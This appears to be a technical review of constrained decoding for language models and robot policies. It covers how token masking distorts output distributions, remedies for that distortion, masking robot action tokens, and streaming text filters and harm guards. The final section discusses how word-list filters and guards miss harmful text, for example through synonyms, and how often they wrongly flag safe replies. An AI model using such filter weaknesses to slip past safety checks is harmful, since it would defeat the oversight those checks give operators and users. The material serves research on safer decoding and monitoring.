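A token is allowed if at least one valid text starts with everything written so far plus that token. With an exact constrainer, the model therefore never reaches a dead end like that of a robot too close to a wall to stop. But the check doesn't account for how likely the model is to write a valid ending.

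### Tokens and grammar symbols

A grammar describes text in units such as names, numbers and brackets. A model's tokens usually have different boundaries. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) illustrates this with a tiny grammar that has two symbols. B is an "a" followed by one or more b's, and C is an "a" followed by one or more c's. Valid texts alternate between the two, starting with B. The model's vocabulary is a, b, c, ab, ac and aba.

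At the start of a text, the constrainer has to allow the token aba, although it matches neither B nor C. The token completes a B (ab) and begins the next symbol with an "a". That symbol has to be a C, so the constrainer can allow only the token c next. The constrainer therefore has to track which symbols the grammar allows next and how much of the current symbol the text already contains.

With a full-sized vocabulary this takes a lot of computation. Some earlier tools took more than a second per token, and others took more than half an hour to prepare each grammar. Park and colleagues built a tool that prepares a grammar about 18 times as fast as a comparable tool and then takes 5 to 32 milliseconds per token. They also found bugs in existing tools, including masks that removed valid tokens.

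Better software can fix all of this. The next problem occurs even if the constrainer is perfect.

### Five random bits

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *The Parser Already Knows*. A model writes five bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so all 32 strings are equally likely. The rule is that a string starting with 0 may contain only 0s. This leaves 17 valid strings: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. Since all the strings were equally likely before the rule, each valid one should have a probability of 1/17, or about 6%.

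Masking gives a different result. Both first bits can lead to a valid string, so the constrainer allows both, and the model writes 0 half the time. After a first 0, the constrainer allows only 0s. The string 00000 therefore has probability 1/2, and each of the other 16 valid strings has probability 1/32.

To get this right, the model's first choice has to take account of what can follow. Let h(v) be the probability that the model would end up with a valid text if it wrote token v and then continued freely. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability of v is

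p*(v) = p(v) h(v) / Σ p(w) h(w), summed over the allowed tokens w

After a 0, the model writes four more 0s with probability 1/16, so h(0) is 1/16. After a 1, every ending is valid, so h(1) is 1. The formula then gives probabilities of 1/17 for starting with 0 and 16/17 for starting with 1. Masking in effect sets h to 1 for every allowed token. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) identifies the formula as a Doob h-transform, a standard way to condition a random process on a future event.

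Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, prove that masking is exact only if h is the same for all allowed tokens, and that calculating h exactly is #P-hard for general grammars, which means no efficient method is known. Exact calculation is feasible for small sets of valid texts, so they measured how far masking was from the correct distribution on such sets with Qwen3-8B. Their measure is the share of probability that would have to move between texts to match the correct distribution, which is 0.44 in the five-bit example. For JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid texts, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

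The error reached 0.996 for sequences of nested brackets, in a test where the unconstrained model would have written a valid sequence about once in ten million attempts. It was 0.418 in another test with the same bracket rules, so its size depends heavily on the set-up.

### The cost in bits

Reddy and colleagues define the feasible mass, α, as the share of next-token probability that the model gives to allowed tokens. Masking divides the probability p(v) of each allowed token v by α, so its new probability is q(v) = p(v)/α.

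A standard measure of how far q is from p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q/p) over the tokens that q produces. For all of these tokens the ratio q/p is 1/α, so the divergence at one step is −log α. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the costs add up over a whole text:

D(q‖p) = E_q[Σ −log α_t], summed over the steps t

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. In the five-bit example, α is 1 at the first step, so that step adds nothing. If the first bit is 1, the later steps add nothing either. If it is 0, the model gives half its probability to the only allowed bit at each of the four remaining steps, so each step adds 1 bit, for a total of 4. Each case occurs half the time, so the average for masking is 2 bits.

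Some of this divergence from the model is unavoidable, because the model gives some probability to invalid strings. The minimum is −log of the probability that text written without masking is valid, here −log₂(17/32), or 0.91 bits. The correct distribution, which gives each valid string probability 1/17, achieves this minimum. The other 1.09 bits are distortion from masking.

Low feasible mass alone is therefore a poor sign of distortion. Suppose an output must start with a brace, and the model gives the brace a probability of 1% because it usually starts with a sentence. At that step −log₂ α is 6.6 bits, but requiring the brace doesn't distort the choice between valid texts, since they all start with it. In the five-bit example, by contrast, the damaging choice comes at the first step, where α is 1 and −log₂ α is zero.

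### Projecting probabilities instead of commands

Masking is also a projection. Reddy and colleagues show that of all distributions over the allowed tokens, the masked one has the smallest KL divergence from the model's own. A robot's filter outputs the nearest safe command, whereas masking produces a distribution from which the software then draws a token.

The result also depends on the distance measure. If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first is ruled out, minimizing ordinary geometric distance gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4, because the missing 0.6 is split equally between the other two. Minimizing KL divergence keeps those two in their original ratio of 3 to 1.

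Projecting at every step also differs from projecting once. If the software could project the distribution over whole strings, it would get the correct distribution, changing the original by 0.91 bits. Projecting the five choices one after another changes it by 2 bits. A robot's filter had the same kind of problem when it corrected each step of an action chunk separately.

A more basic difference is that masking does not measure how close words are in meaning, so when a mask removes a word, the most probable word left may mean something unrelated.

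*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) gives an example from PyTorch, a machine-learning library. A programmer needs the function that calculates a matrix's rank. Newer versions of the library have moved it from torch.matrix_rank to torch.linalg.matrix_rank. The model gives the old name a probability of 57%, the new name 19%, and matrix_power, an unrelated function, 0.2%. With masking, it writes matrix_power 58% of the time. The constrainer has to allow the token "matrix" because matrix_power exists. By the time it can forbid "rank", the model has already written "matrix_", and "power" is the most likely continuation still allowed.

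### Type checking in TypeScript

The constrainers in these examples correctly distinguish valid texts from invalid ones. This is much harder for a full programming language, as Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) show in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*. They tested a published constrainer for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that checks whether each value has the right type, such as number or text.

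Six models attempted the 159 programming problems of the HumanEval benchmark. The weakest and strongest also attempted the 390 problems of a second benchmark, MBPP. Each model had ten runs at each of three temperatures, a setting for how random its choices are. A program counted as correct if it passed all its tests, and the model had 300 seconds and 1,000 tokens to write it. These are the HumanEval results at a temperature of 0.1:

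| Model | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, constrained | Compiled, unconstrained | Compiled, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.4% | 50.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 98.3% | 94.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% |

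Unconstrained decoding solved more problems in every setting, and the difference was statistically significant in all but two. The constraint didn't even reliably produce more programs that compile, which is its main purpose.

The main cause is that the constrainer rejects some valid programs. In TypeScript, for example, a function may call another function that the program defines further down, but the constrainer doesn't support this. In one problem, an unconstrained model called a function named isPalindrome and defined it afterwards. Under the constraint, the model wrote "is", but the constrainer blocked the rest of the name. The model then completed it as isNaN, a built-in function that checks whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated the same tokens until it ran out of time or space.

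Of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without the constraint, the constrainer would have rejected 982. Biagiola and colleagues also measured the probability the model assigned to the finished programs. At a temperature of 0.1, the constrained programs were significantly less probable than the unconstrained ones in 22% of problems on average, and the attempts that ran out of time or tokens were especially improbable. When both methods solved a problem, their programs were about equally probable.

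Running out of time or tokens explains only part of the loss. It happened in 3.5% of Qwen-2.5-32B's constrained attempts, while the gap in correct programs was 10 percentage points. Some other attempts failed because the constrainer crashed. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against this tool, but it doesn't show that a complete type checker would do harm.

### A complete constrainer

The same paper also tests a complete constrainer. The models had to write configuration files in TOML, which has a grammar simple enough for the constrainer to cover in full. Biagiola and colleagues then removed optional features from the grammar to see how much worse the output gets when the constrainer is incomplete. The table shows how often the output exactly matched the reference file over ten runs of 100 tasks.

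| Constraint | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| Comments forbidden | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| All optional spaces forbidden | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| Only the space before "=" forbidden | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar improved the 2B model's result by 54% and the 32B model's by 2.5% (one percentage point), both in relative terms. It made no difference to the result of the 80B model, which made hardly any syntax errors without it.

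The last row is surprising because the largest model almost never succeeded when the space before an equals sign was forbidden, even though that space is optional and has no meaning in TOML. The model ran out of time in 86.5% of its attempts, compared with 8.3% under the complete grammar, so slow decoding may be part of the reason. Token boundaries may also contribute, because many vocabularies have a single token for a space followed by a symbol, and the rule would forbid the token that the model normally uses.

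### Results on newer models

The six models in the TypeScript experiment date from 2024 or earlier. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including four from the Qwen3.5 family, and concluded that masking itself does no harm. It attributes the losses in earlier studies mainly to differences in prompts and output formats.

Their proof holds the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed, and assumes that there is one correct answer, which the constrainer allows. Masking divides that answer's probability by α at every step. Since α is never above 1, this never lowers the probability.

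The five-bit example is consistent with this. Masking raises the probability of 00000 from 1/32 to 1/2 but leaves the probability of 10110 at 1/32. If 10110 is the correct answer, the correct distribution would nearly double its probability, to 1/17. The TypeScript results don't contradict the proof, because the constrainer used there rejects some correct programs.

In one experiment, models had to join the last letters of several names. A second model then extracted the answer from their written reasoning, with or without masking. Masking raised accuracy for all six Qwen models by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points (from 86.8% to 89.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, for example). The constrainer also had information about what a possible answer looks like, so the improvement doesn't come from the format alone.

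Constraints can help much more when a model makes many formatting errors. In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), sampling more randomly cut the accuracy of one model's function calls from 63.9% to 22.3%, mostly because the output broke the required format. Constraints restored accuracy to nearly its original level.

Reddy and colleagues disagree with the conclusion that masking is harmless. They gave models mathematics problems with a plain prompt, with a prompt that described a JSON format, and with the same JSON prompt plus masking. Their 14B model answered 76.0%, 70.8% and 47.6% correctly, respectively. Masking thus seems to lower accuracy far more than the JSON prompt does.

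However, this comparison checked only whether the answer was right. A model without masking could write out its working before answering and get credit even if it ignored the format. If the format has only an answer field, as in one of the paper's examples, masking prevents the model from writing out its working. This probably explains much of the drop, and it would reconcile the two papers, since Nguyen and colleagues hold the reasoning fixed.

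None of these experiments included the strongest closed models. The TOML results suggest that a model with nearly perfect syntax gains little from a complete constrainer, but can still lose a lot from an incomplete one.

### Sampling closer to the correct distribution

If masking distorts the choice between valid texts, better sampling can correct the distortion. If the model is bad at writing in the required form, sampling from the correct distribution will still give poor answers, and the model needs a draft or further training.

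AdapTrack corrects the distortion by backtracking. It starts with an estimate of h = 1 for every token and lowers the estimate whenever the constrainer forbids a continuation. If this reduces the corrected probability of an earlier token from p to p′, AdapTrack keeps that token with probability p′/p, and otherwise goes back and chooses another.

Suppose the model starts the five-bit string with 0. The constrainer forbids 1 as the next bit, so the estimate of h(0) falls to 1/2, and the probability of starting with 0 falls from 1/2 to 1/3. AdapTrack therefore keeps the 0 with probability 2/3. As the string grows, this probability falls further, to 1/5, 1/9 and finally 1/17, so 00000 appears exactly as often as it should. In the PyTorch example, the probability of "matrix" falls from 60% to 0.55%, and AdapTrack almost always goes back and tries another name.

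Li and colleagues tested this on 419 TensorFlow functions that need a longer name in version 2. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B wrote the correct new name in 6.0% of cases without a constraint, 11.0% with masking and 50.6% with AdapTrack. They designed this test to provoke the problem, so ordinary code shows smaller gains. On HumanEval, the largest relative gain over masking was 7.84%, for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B. It solved 65.4% of problems without a constraint, 64.2% with masking and 69.2% with AdapTrack. But backtracking can't recover a correct program that the constrainer rejects. On MBPP, StarCoder2 7B solved 56.7% of problems without a constraint, 52.1% with masking and 54.4% with AdapTrack.

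Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, use Markov chain sampling, which revises a finished text repeatedly. The software cuts the text at a random point and has the model write a new ending with masking. It accepts the new text with probability

min(1, P(new) q(old | new) / (P(old) q(new | old)))

P is the model's own probability for a text, and q(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new text from the old one. Dividing by q cancels masking's bias towards texts it proposes too often.

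If the software generates each five-bit proposal from scratch, it always accepts a change from 00000 to a string starting with 1, but accepts the reverse change only one time in 16. The probability of 00000 falls from 50% to 27% after one round and 16% after two, and approaches 1/17 with more rounds.

On three sets of benchmark tasks, ten rounds reduced the measured divergence by a factor of 2.1 to 5.1 compared with masking, depending on where the software cut the text. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also had a model write test scripts for SQLite, a database program. Only 2 of 500 freely written scripts followed the required grammar, so discarding the invalid ones would have been very slow. Tests from the best version of their method exercised 33.7% of the program's branches, compared with 28.3% for masking. That version was slightly further from the model's own distribution than the other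 two, so the samples closest to that distribution aren't always the most useful.

### Bias correction from the parser

Özgü and colleagues estimate h in advance. For each grammar, the language model writes 1,000 texts freely. For every token, the software records the parser's state, the part of the current symbol already written, and whether the whole text turned out to be valid. They train a small statistical model to predict from this information whether a text will end up valid. During generation, the software multiplies each allowed token's probability by the prediction.

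The partly written symbol is useful because tokens don't always match whole symbols. In one grammar, the operators include bvand, bvlshr and bvor. After the tokens "b" and "v", no operator is complete, so the parser's state hasn't changed, but only these three operators are still possible.

On 14 grammars for bit operations, the correction reduced the average divergence from the correct distribution to between a fifth and a quarter of what it was with masking. On four database queries the results were mixed, and masking was better on one. Özgü and colleagues measured how faithful the outputs were to the model but did not measure whether they solved the task. The method needs enough valid texts to learn from. If only 2 in 500 are valid, as with the SQLite scripts, the training set would contain about four texts.

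### Drafting before constraining

Reddy and colleagues first let the model write a draft without masking. The software adds this draft to the prompt, and the model writes the final output with masking. In one example, the task is to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81. With masking alone, the model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, but with a draft it gave the correct answer, 14.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, drafting raised a 1B model's accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0%, and a 14B model's from 86.4% to 95.2%. On the harder problems in the three-way comparison above, the 14B model reached 58.6%, up from 47.6% with masking alone.

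Reddy and colleagues attribute this to feasible mass. With the draft in its context, the model gives more probability to the tokens the format requires, so masking changes less. But a draft also lets the model work out the answer, and the main results don't separate the two effects. A comparison with a format that has its own field for the working would be useful.

### Training under the constraint

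Training can instead make the model more likely to write what the constrainer accepts. Biagiola and colleagues fine-tuned two models with a reward of 1 for each program the TypeScript constrainer accepted and 0 otherwise. With the constraint on, Qwen-2.5-32B's HumanEval score rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without the constraint. For Gemma-2-2B, the gap between constrained and unconstrained scores nearly closed, but only because the unconstrained score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%.

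This reward doesn't depend on whether the program works, so a model can earn it with acceptable but wrong programs. The training problems also came from the same benchmarks as the test problems. About a quarter of the HumanEval problems were in the training set, so the improvement on new problems may be smaller.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards for meaning as well as form. The model writes several outputs with masking on. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each output, without masking, on how probable it is given the input and how well it predicts the input. The second score penalizes vague outputs that would fit almost any input.

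This raised scores by an average of 9.8 points compared with masking alone, across three tasks and three Llama models. The largest gain was in translating English into glosses, a written notation for sign language. There the 1B model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 34.2 to 57.0.

Both rewards seem necessary. On a task of finding names of people and places, an 8B model's score fell from 75.2 to 59.7 after training with only the second reward, and rose to 78.7 after training with both. But the untrained model scored 85.7 on this task with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts in parallel and picks the most probable. Tuccio and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

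The remedies also differ in when they need extra computation:

| Remedy | Extra work for each text | Work when the rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | Rewriting after each backtrack | None |
| Markov chain sampling | Up to ten partial or full rewrites in these tests | None |
| Correction from the parser | Little or none (2.5 to 3.6 seconds per text, against 3.0 with masking) | 1,000 free texts and up to five minutes of training |
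| Drafting | One free draft | None |
| Training under the constraint | None | A new training run |

A service that receives a different JSON format with each request can't retrain its model every time, so drafting or backtracking suits it better. A company that uses one format for millions of requests may spend less on a training run than on writing a draft for each request.

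## Can physical limits be enforced by masking a robot model's action tokens?

Some robot models output their actions as tokens, so software can mask those too. But the constrainer can check a token against a speed or position limit only if the token can be translated into the motion it causes. The difficulty of that translation depends mainly on how the model encodes motions as tokens.

### One token per coordinate

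The simplest scheme gives each coordinate its own token at each time step. *RT-1* (2022) divides the range of each coordinate into 256 equal bins, and each token represents one bin. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained a vision-language model to write actions this way. At each step it outputs tokens for whether to stop, the hand's movement along x, y and z, its rotation about three axes, and the gripper's opening.

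Suppose the hand can move up to 50 millimetres in either direction along each axis in one step. Each bin is then 0.39 millimetres wide. Counting from 0, token 241 in the x position means a movement of 44.3 millimetres, and token 200 means 28.3. Replacing token 241 with token 200 shortens only that step's movement along the x axis.

RT-2 already uses masking. When it controls a robot, it can output only valid action tokens. This guarantees that the robot receives a command, but it doesn't rule out any speed or direction.

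### One token for many moments

Binning produces long token sequences. A one-second chunk of actions for a two-armed shirt-folding robot takes 700 tokens. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to 53 on average by compressing each chunk as a whole.

1. It rescales each coordinate so that nearly all training values lie between −1 and 1.
2. A discrete cosine transform rewrites each coordinate's course over the chunk as a sum of waves, from a constant to a rapid oscillation. The size of each wave is its coefficient.
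3. The software multiplies the coefficients by 10 and rounds them.
4. It lists the slowest waves of all coordinates first, then merges common runs of numbers into single tokens.

For example, one coordinate of the hand's velocity might be scaled so that 1 means 20 cm/s. Over four steps, that velocity should fall from 20 cm/s to 16, 8 and then 0.

| Coefficients | Decoded speeds (cm/s) |
|---|---|
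| 11, 8, −1, 0 (the intended motion, rounded) | 20.5, 16.3, 7.7, −0.5 |
| 11, 6, −1, 0 (second coefficient changed) | 17.8, 15.2, 8.8, 2.2 |

Rounding alone puts the first step over a 20 cm/s limit. If a constrainer forbids the 8 and the model outputs 6 instead, the first step is back within the limit, but the hand is still moving when it should have stopped.

The merging in step 4 also makes tokens cover different numbers of coefficients, so a sequence may decode to too many or too few. In a test reported in *ReAT* (2026), each chunk needed exactly 112 coefficients, one for each of seven coordinates at each of 16 steps, and 263 of the 300 sequences that the policy sampled had the wrong number. According to *ActionCodec2* (2026), the robot then stands still for the whole chunk, unless the software adds zeros or cuts off the excess. Adding zeros can be risky because, if the model left out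 a coefficient early in the list, all the later ones are one place off, and a value meant for the elbow may go to the wrist.

Masking solves this problem. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) calculates in advance whether the tokens still available can supply exactly the missing number of coefficients. If a chunk needs 112 coefficients and has 110, the mask removes every token that covers three or more. It also limits the number of tokens so that the chunk is ready on time. The check is easy because it only requires adding counts, whereas most physical limits can't be checked by addition.

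### Judging a token against a physical limit

To test a token against a physical limit, the constrainer has to decode the token into a motion, predict the resulting state, and compare that state with the limit.

A constrainer that tests the decoded values can still check the limit accurately when the model uses bins or rounded coefficients. But binning and rounding restrict which motions the model can request, and they can push a demonstration that was just within the limit over it. In the four-step example, rounding can change a speed by up to 1.9 cm/s. With 256 bins over the same range, the largest change is 0.08 cm/s.

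A bigger difficulty is that the limit on one coordinate may depend on others the model hasn't generated yet. Under a 250 mm/s limit and five commands a second, the hand may move 50 millimetres per step. Suppose the intended movement is 40 millimetres along x and 40 upwards along z, 57 in total. The constrainer has to allow the 40 along x because the rest of the movement could still be small, but this leaves at most 30 millimetres for z. The hand then rises at 37° instead of 45°. Shortening the whole command would give 35 millimetres in each direction. Masking makes the whole correction in the last coordinates, and RT-2 generates z after x and y.

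With FAST, the first coefficient in the example sets the average speed, so 11 means an average of 11 cm/s. The constrainer can immediately forbid any value above 20, because no later coefficient changes the average. But whether a single step will be too fast also depends on the later coefficients. If the constrainer allows every token that has some safe continuation, the model may later be left with only improbable tokens, which is the distortion described in the previous section.

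Other tokenisers may suit this check better. In *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one whose first token decodes to a rough version of the whole action chunk, which later tokens refine. A constrainer could test the rough motion early, although the refinements could still break the limit. The researchers designed this order to make control better and faster, and did not test it with safety limits.

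The prediction and the final test can fail for the same reasons as in a motion filter, such as a missed obstacle or an arm that lags behind its commands.

### SafeDec

*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) applied masking to simulated mobile robots that search a house for objects. Each token is a complete action, such as driving 20 centimetres forward or turning by 30°, so masking doesn't have to account for coordinates not yet written.

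The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating how measured quantities may change over time. It can also be used to calculate a score for how far a motion is from breaking a rule. One rule kept the robot out of certain regions, and another kept it inside an allowed area. A third kept it out of one region until it had visited another, and a fourth kept it from returning to a region it had left.

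For every possible action, SafeDec predicts the robot's next position with a simple model of driving and turning, then checks the path so far plus that position against the rule. The hard version masks every action that would break it. The soft version adds β·exp(αr) to the action's logit (the number the software converts into a probability), where r is the action's score. With α = 1 and β = 10, an action with a score of −0.2 becomes 56 times less likely relative to one with a score of +0.2, but it remains possible.

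The main baseline was a filter that replaced a forbidden action with a fixed safe one, such as turning on the spot. The table averages the results over the four rules and three robot policies, with 200 episodes for each combination.

| Method | Followed the rule | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 75.9% | 81.0% |
| Filter with a fixed safe action | 100% | 70.6% |
| Hard masking | 100% | 73.5% |
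| Soft version | 90.5% | 77.9% |

Hard masking completed more tasks than the filter in all 12 combinations, by 0.5 to 5 percentage points. This is decent evidence that the model's second choice is better than a fixed fallback. But the filter was crude because it ignored the policy's original action, whereas projection stays close to that action.

The perfect rule-following also depended on correct predictions. When Kapoor and colleagues added errors of about 1 centimetre and 1° per step, the robots broke the rules slightly more often. In a separate test with fragile and dangerous objects, hard masking cut the safety cost of a policy already trained for safety from 0.205 to 0.015, while success fell from 86.5% to 82.0%.

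Checking only one step ahead can also lead the robot into a dead end. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) adapted the soft version to six combinations of household task and policy. The adapted method reduced the safety cost by 36 to 88%, but success fell by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points. Episodes also became shorter, so part of the lower cost came from robots that stopped before finishing.

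Their own method usually keeps the action the policy chose. It reconsiders mainly when the robot is about to repeat a move that has just failed or caused a collision. It then also scores how promising each alternative is for finishing the task. Success stayed within 2.5 points of the unmodified policy, but the safety cost fell by only 2 to 58%. This score had mixed effects when they tested it separately, so much of the benefit may come from intervening less often.

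### Looking ahead to the end of the rule

Some rules can't be checked one step at a time. Suppose a robot has to reach a charger 8 metres straight ahead and has 41 steps left. Driving there takes 40 steps of 20 centimetres. If the robot turns away once, it has to turn back, which uses two steps in total and leaves only 39. The first turn breaks no rule when it happens, but it makes the charger unreachable in time.

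*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) handles such rules with a second policy, trained only to satisfy the rule. For each possible action, the software simulates taking that action and then following the second policy until the deadline. If the rule holds at the end, the action stays available.

The method then changes the robot model's distribution as little as possible while giving probability only to available actions. It measures the change by KL divergence, so the result is ordinary masking, as with text tokens. The method differs from SafeDec in how it decides which actions to mask. Yüksel and Aksaray prove that the robot always satisfies the rule if the simulation matches reality and the second policy can satisfy the rule from the start.

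They tested this in a simulated house where the robot had to find a laptop, visit three regions within 180 steps, and stay out of two others. They trained the second policy in two ways, called funnel and TGPO, and ran each combination 200 times.

| Robot model | Found laptop, no constraint | With funnel policy | With TGPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC (trained by imitation) | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
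| PoliFormer (reinforcement learning) | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe (imitation, then reinforcement learning) | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

The robots satisfied the rule in every constrained run and in none of the unconstrained ones. The unconstrained models had no information about the three regions, so their score of zero means little. The proof predicts 100% compliance when the simulation is exact, so the constrained result doesn't show how well the method works on a real robot.

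The differences in task success are more informative. The imitation-trained model's success fell the most, probably because the detours took it to places unlike those in its demonstrations. The choice of second policy also mattered, because the mask removes actions that TGPO can't recover from, even if a better second policy could. Yüksel and Aksaray did not run SafeDec or a motion filter on the same task, so the case for looking ahead depends on the argument about deadlines.

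### Meta-Ctrl

Language models can also write a robot's plan as text, such as a list of actions in JSON. The plan's tokens must form valid actions, and the actions must be in an order that makes sense. For example, the robot must open the dishwasher before it puts a plate inside.

If a constrainer used one automaton (a table of states and the transitions between them) to track both the half-written action and the state of the room, it would need a state for every combination of the two. For a typical household task, that means 350 million states and 107 terabytes of memory, according to *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026). *Meta-Ctrl* therefore uses one automaton for tokens and another for completed actions, which it calls meta-tokens. Together, the two have 57,000 states and need 1.6 gigabytes. The split loses nothing as long as each action can be written as only one sequence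 of tokens.

To address the distortion from plain masking, Meta-Ctrl also multiplies each token's probability by the estimated chance that the rest of the plan will satisfy the rules. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on 342 tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated household.

| Method | Reached the goal | Plan ran without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 21.3% | 23.6% |
| Masking for valid syntax only | 1.4% | 97.3% |
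| Search through the automaton, no language model | 83.8% | 93.1% |
| Masking with both kinds of rule | 81.7% | 87.5% |
| Meta-Ctrl | 90.4% | 97.7% |

With syntax rules alone, the model wrote short, valid plans that achieved almost nothing. Most of Meta-Ctrl's improvement comes from the action rules, which include the task's goal. A plain search under the same rules reached 83.8% without a language model. Estimating future success added almost nine points over masking with the same rules.

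The results depend on how much of the task someone can write down. On BEHAVIOR, a benchmark whose prompts describe objects in less detail, success rose only from 10% to 34%, and the rules rejected 17% of the reference plans.

On a real tabletop arm, all 60 plans across three tasks were valid with Meta-Ctrl, compared with 3 of 60 without it. The robot successfully carried out 51 of the 60 valid plans, and the rest failed because of perception or grasping errors. The guarantee applies to the robot's estimate of the scene. If the robot detects a closed door as open, a plan that moves the gripper into the door still counts as valid.

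Meta-Ctrl can't enforce a limit such as 250 mm/s, because its automata can't do arithmetic on continuous quantities. It controls which actions the robot takes and in what order, while other software controls the motion.

### When to mask and when to edit the motion

Masking works best when each token is a complete action and the rule concerns places or the order of actions. The constrainer can then test every option, and any replacement comes from the model's own candidates. Kapoor and colleagues add that editing an action after the model has chosen it can leave the model with a false record of what the robot did. With masking, the model's next tokens are conditioned on the action actually taken. Within a chunk, this could also let the rest of the motion adapt when the first step is forbidden.

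For limits on speed, distance or force, editing the decoded motion is usually better than masking tokens. A filter applied there can adjust all the coordinates together, so it can slow the hand without bending its path. With FAST tokens, a mask can't change one moment of the motion without changing others.

The filter can also react sooner than masking. Pertsch and colleagues' model needs about 0.75 seconds to generate a one-second chunk of motion. If a person reaches into the workspace after a chunk has been generated, masking cannot change the motion until the next chunk, whereas the braking filter described earlier checks the motion up to 1,000 times a second.

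Many robot models also have no action tokens to mask when they run. Flow-matching policies don't output any, and Liu and colleagues describe models that use action tokens only during training.

None of these experiments enforced a physical limit by masking a robot arm's motion tokens and compared the result with filtering the same decoded motions. Kim and colleagues also found limited evidence for safety measures that act while a policy generates its actions. The case for filtering an arm's motion therefore rests mostly on geometry and timing, while support for masking comes from robots that choose among a small number of whole actions.

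## What happens when a rule concerns meaning or effects but the filter edits text?

"Take two tablets every four hours" is good advice for one medicine and dangerous for another. Whether the sentence does harm depends on the question it answers, the rest of the reply and the person who follows it. A filter's only input is text, so it has to use certain words, partial replies or command strings as signs of harm.

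People also disagree about what counts as harmful. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by a guard, a classifier that scores a model's replies for harm. A third of these were not genuine mistakes, because either the test's label was wrong or the test followed a different policy.

### Banning words

A list of banned words blocks harmless uses of those words and misses harmful text that contains none of them. Lenin and colleagues give examples of harmless uses that such a list blocks, such as "crack" in a pastry, "shoot" in photography and "kill the lights".

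Software can enforce a word list exactly. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a filter that blocks a reply once two patterns have both appeared in it. In a harmless demonstration, the patterns are the whole words "color" and "shape", and the text arrives in chunks. The first chunk, "color", matches, but the next begins with an "s", so the word becomes "colors" and no longer matches. Later "color" appears again, followed by a space, which makes the match permanent. When "shape" arrives, the filter withholds it, although the next letter might have been an "s", making the word "shapes".

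Frost proves that this filter makes the same decisions as one that rescans the whole text after every chunk. Two separate implementations matched the rescanning filter in all 101,653 test cases. But Frost claims only that the filter follows its word list, not that the list captures harm. The remaining error comes from translating harm into words, much as AEGIS could keep its distance from an obstacle while the elbow hit something else.

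If the filter masks banned words, the model may output a synonym, which keeps the meaning the filter was supposed to remove. It may instead output an unrelated word that makes the sentence wrong, as in the matrix_power example.

A trained guard can judge context, but it may still react to single words. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes guards that stop a reply at the word "overdose" even when the reply is about preventing overdoses.

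### Judging an unfinished reply

A guard can judge a complete reply more reliably than a partial one, but the user then has to wait for the whole reply. At 40 tokens per second, a reply of 160 tokens takes four seconds. Many services therefore show text as the model writes it, and a streaming guard checks each new piece.

The beginning of a reply is often ambiguous. Lenin and colleagues' example is "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. Checking a reply repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a guard checks each safe reply 16 times, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time, it will stop about 15% of them. Successive checks of the same text usually give similar results, so the real increase is smaller.

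Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, measured how well a guard trained on complete replies judges partial ones. They also trained guards for partial text, using 29,000 prompts and replies with a harm label for each word. A language model labelled the sentences, and software then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful. The table shows the share of safe replies that each guard wrongly flagged.

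| Size of guard (parameters) | Trained on complete replies, judging complete replies | Same training, judging partial replies | Trained for partial replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.2% | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| 7 billion | 6.7% | 36.8% | 2.3% |

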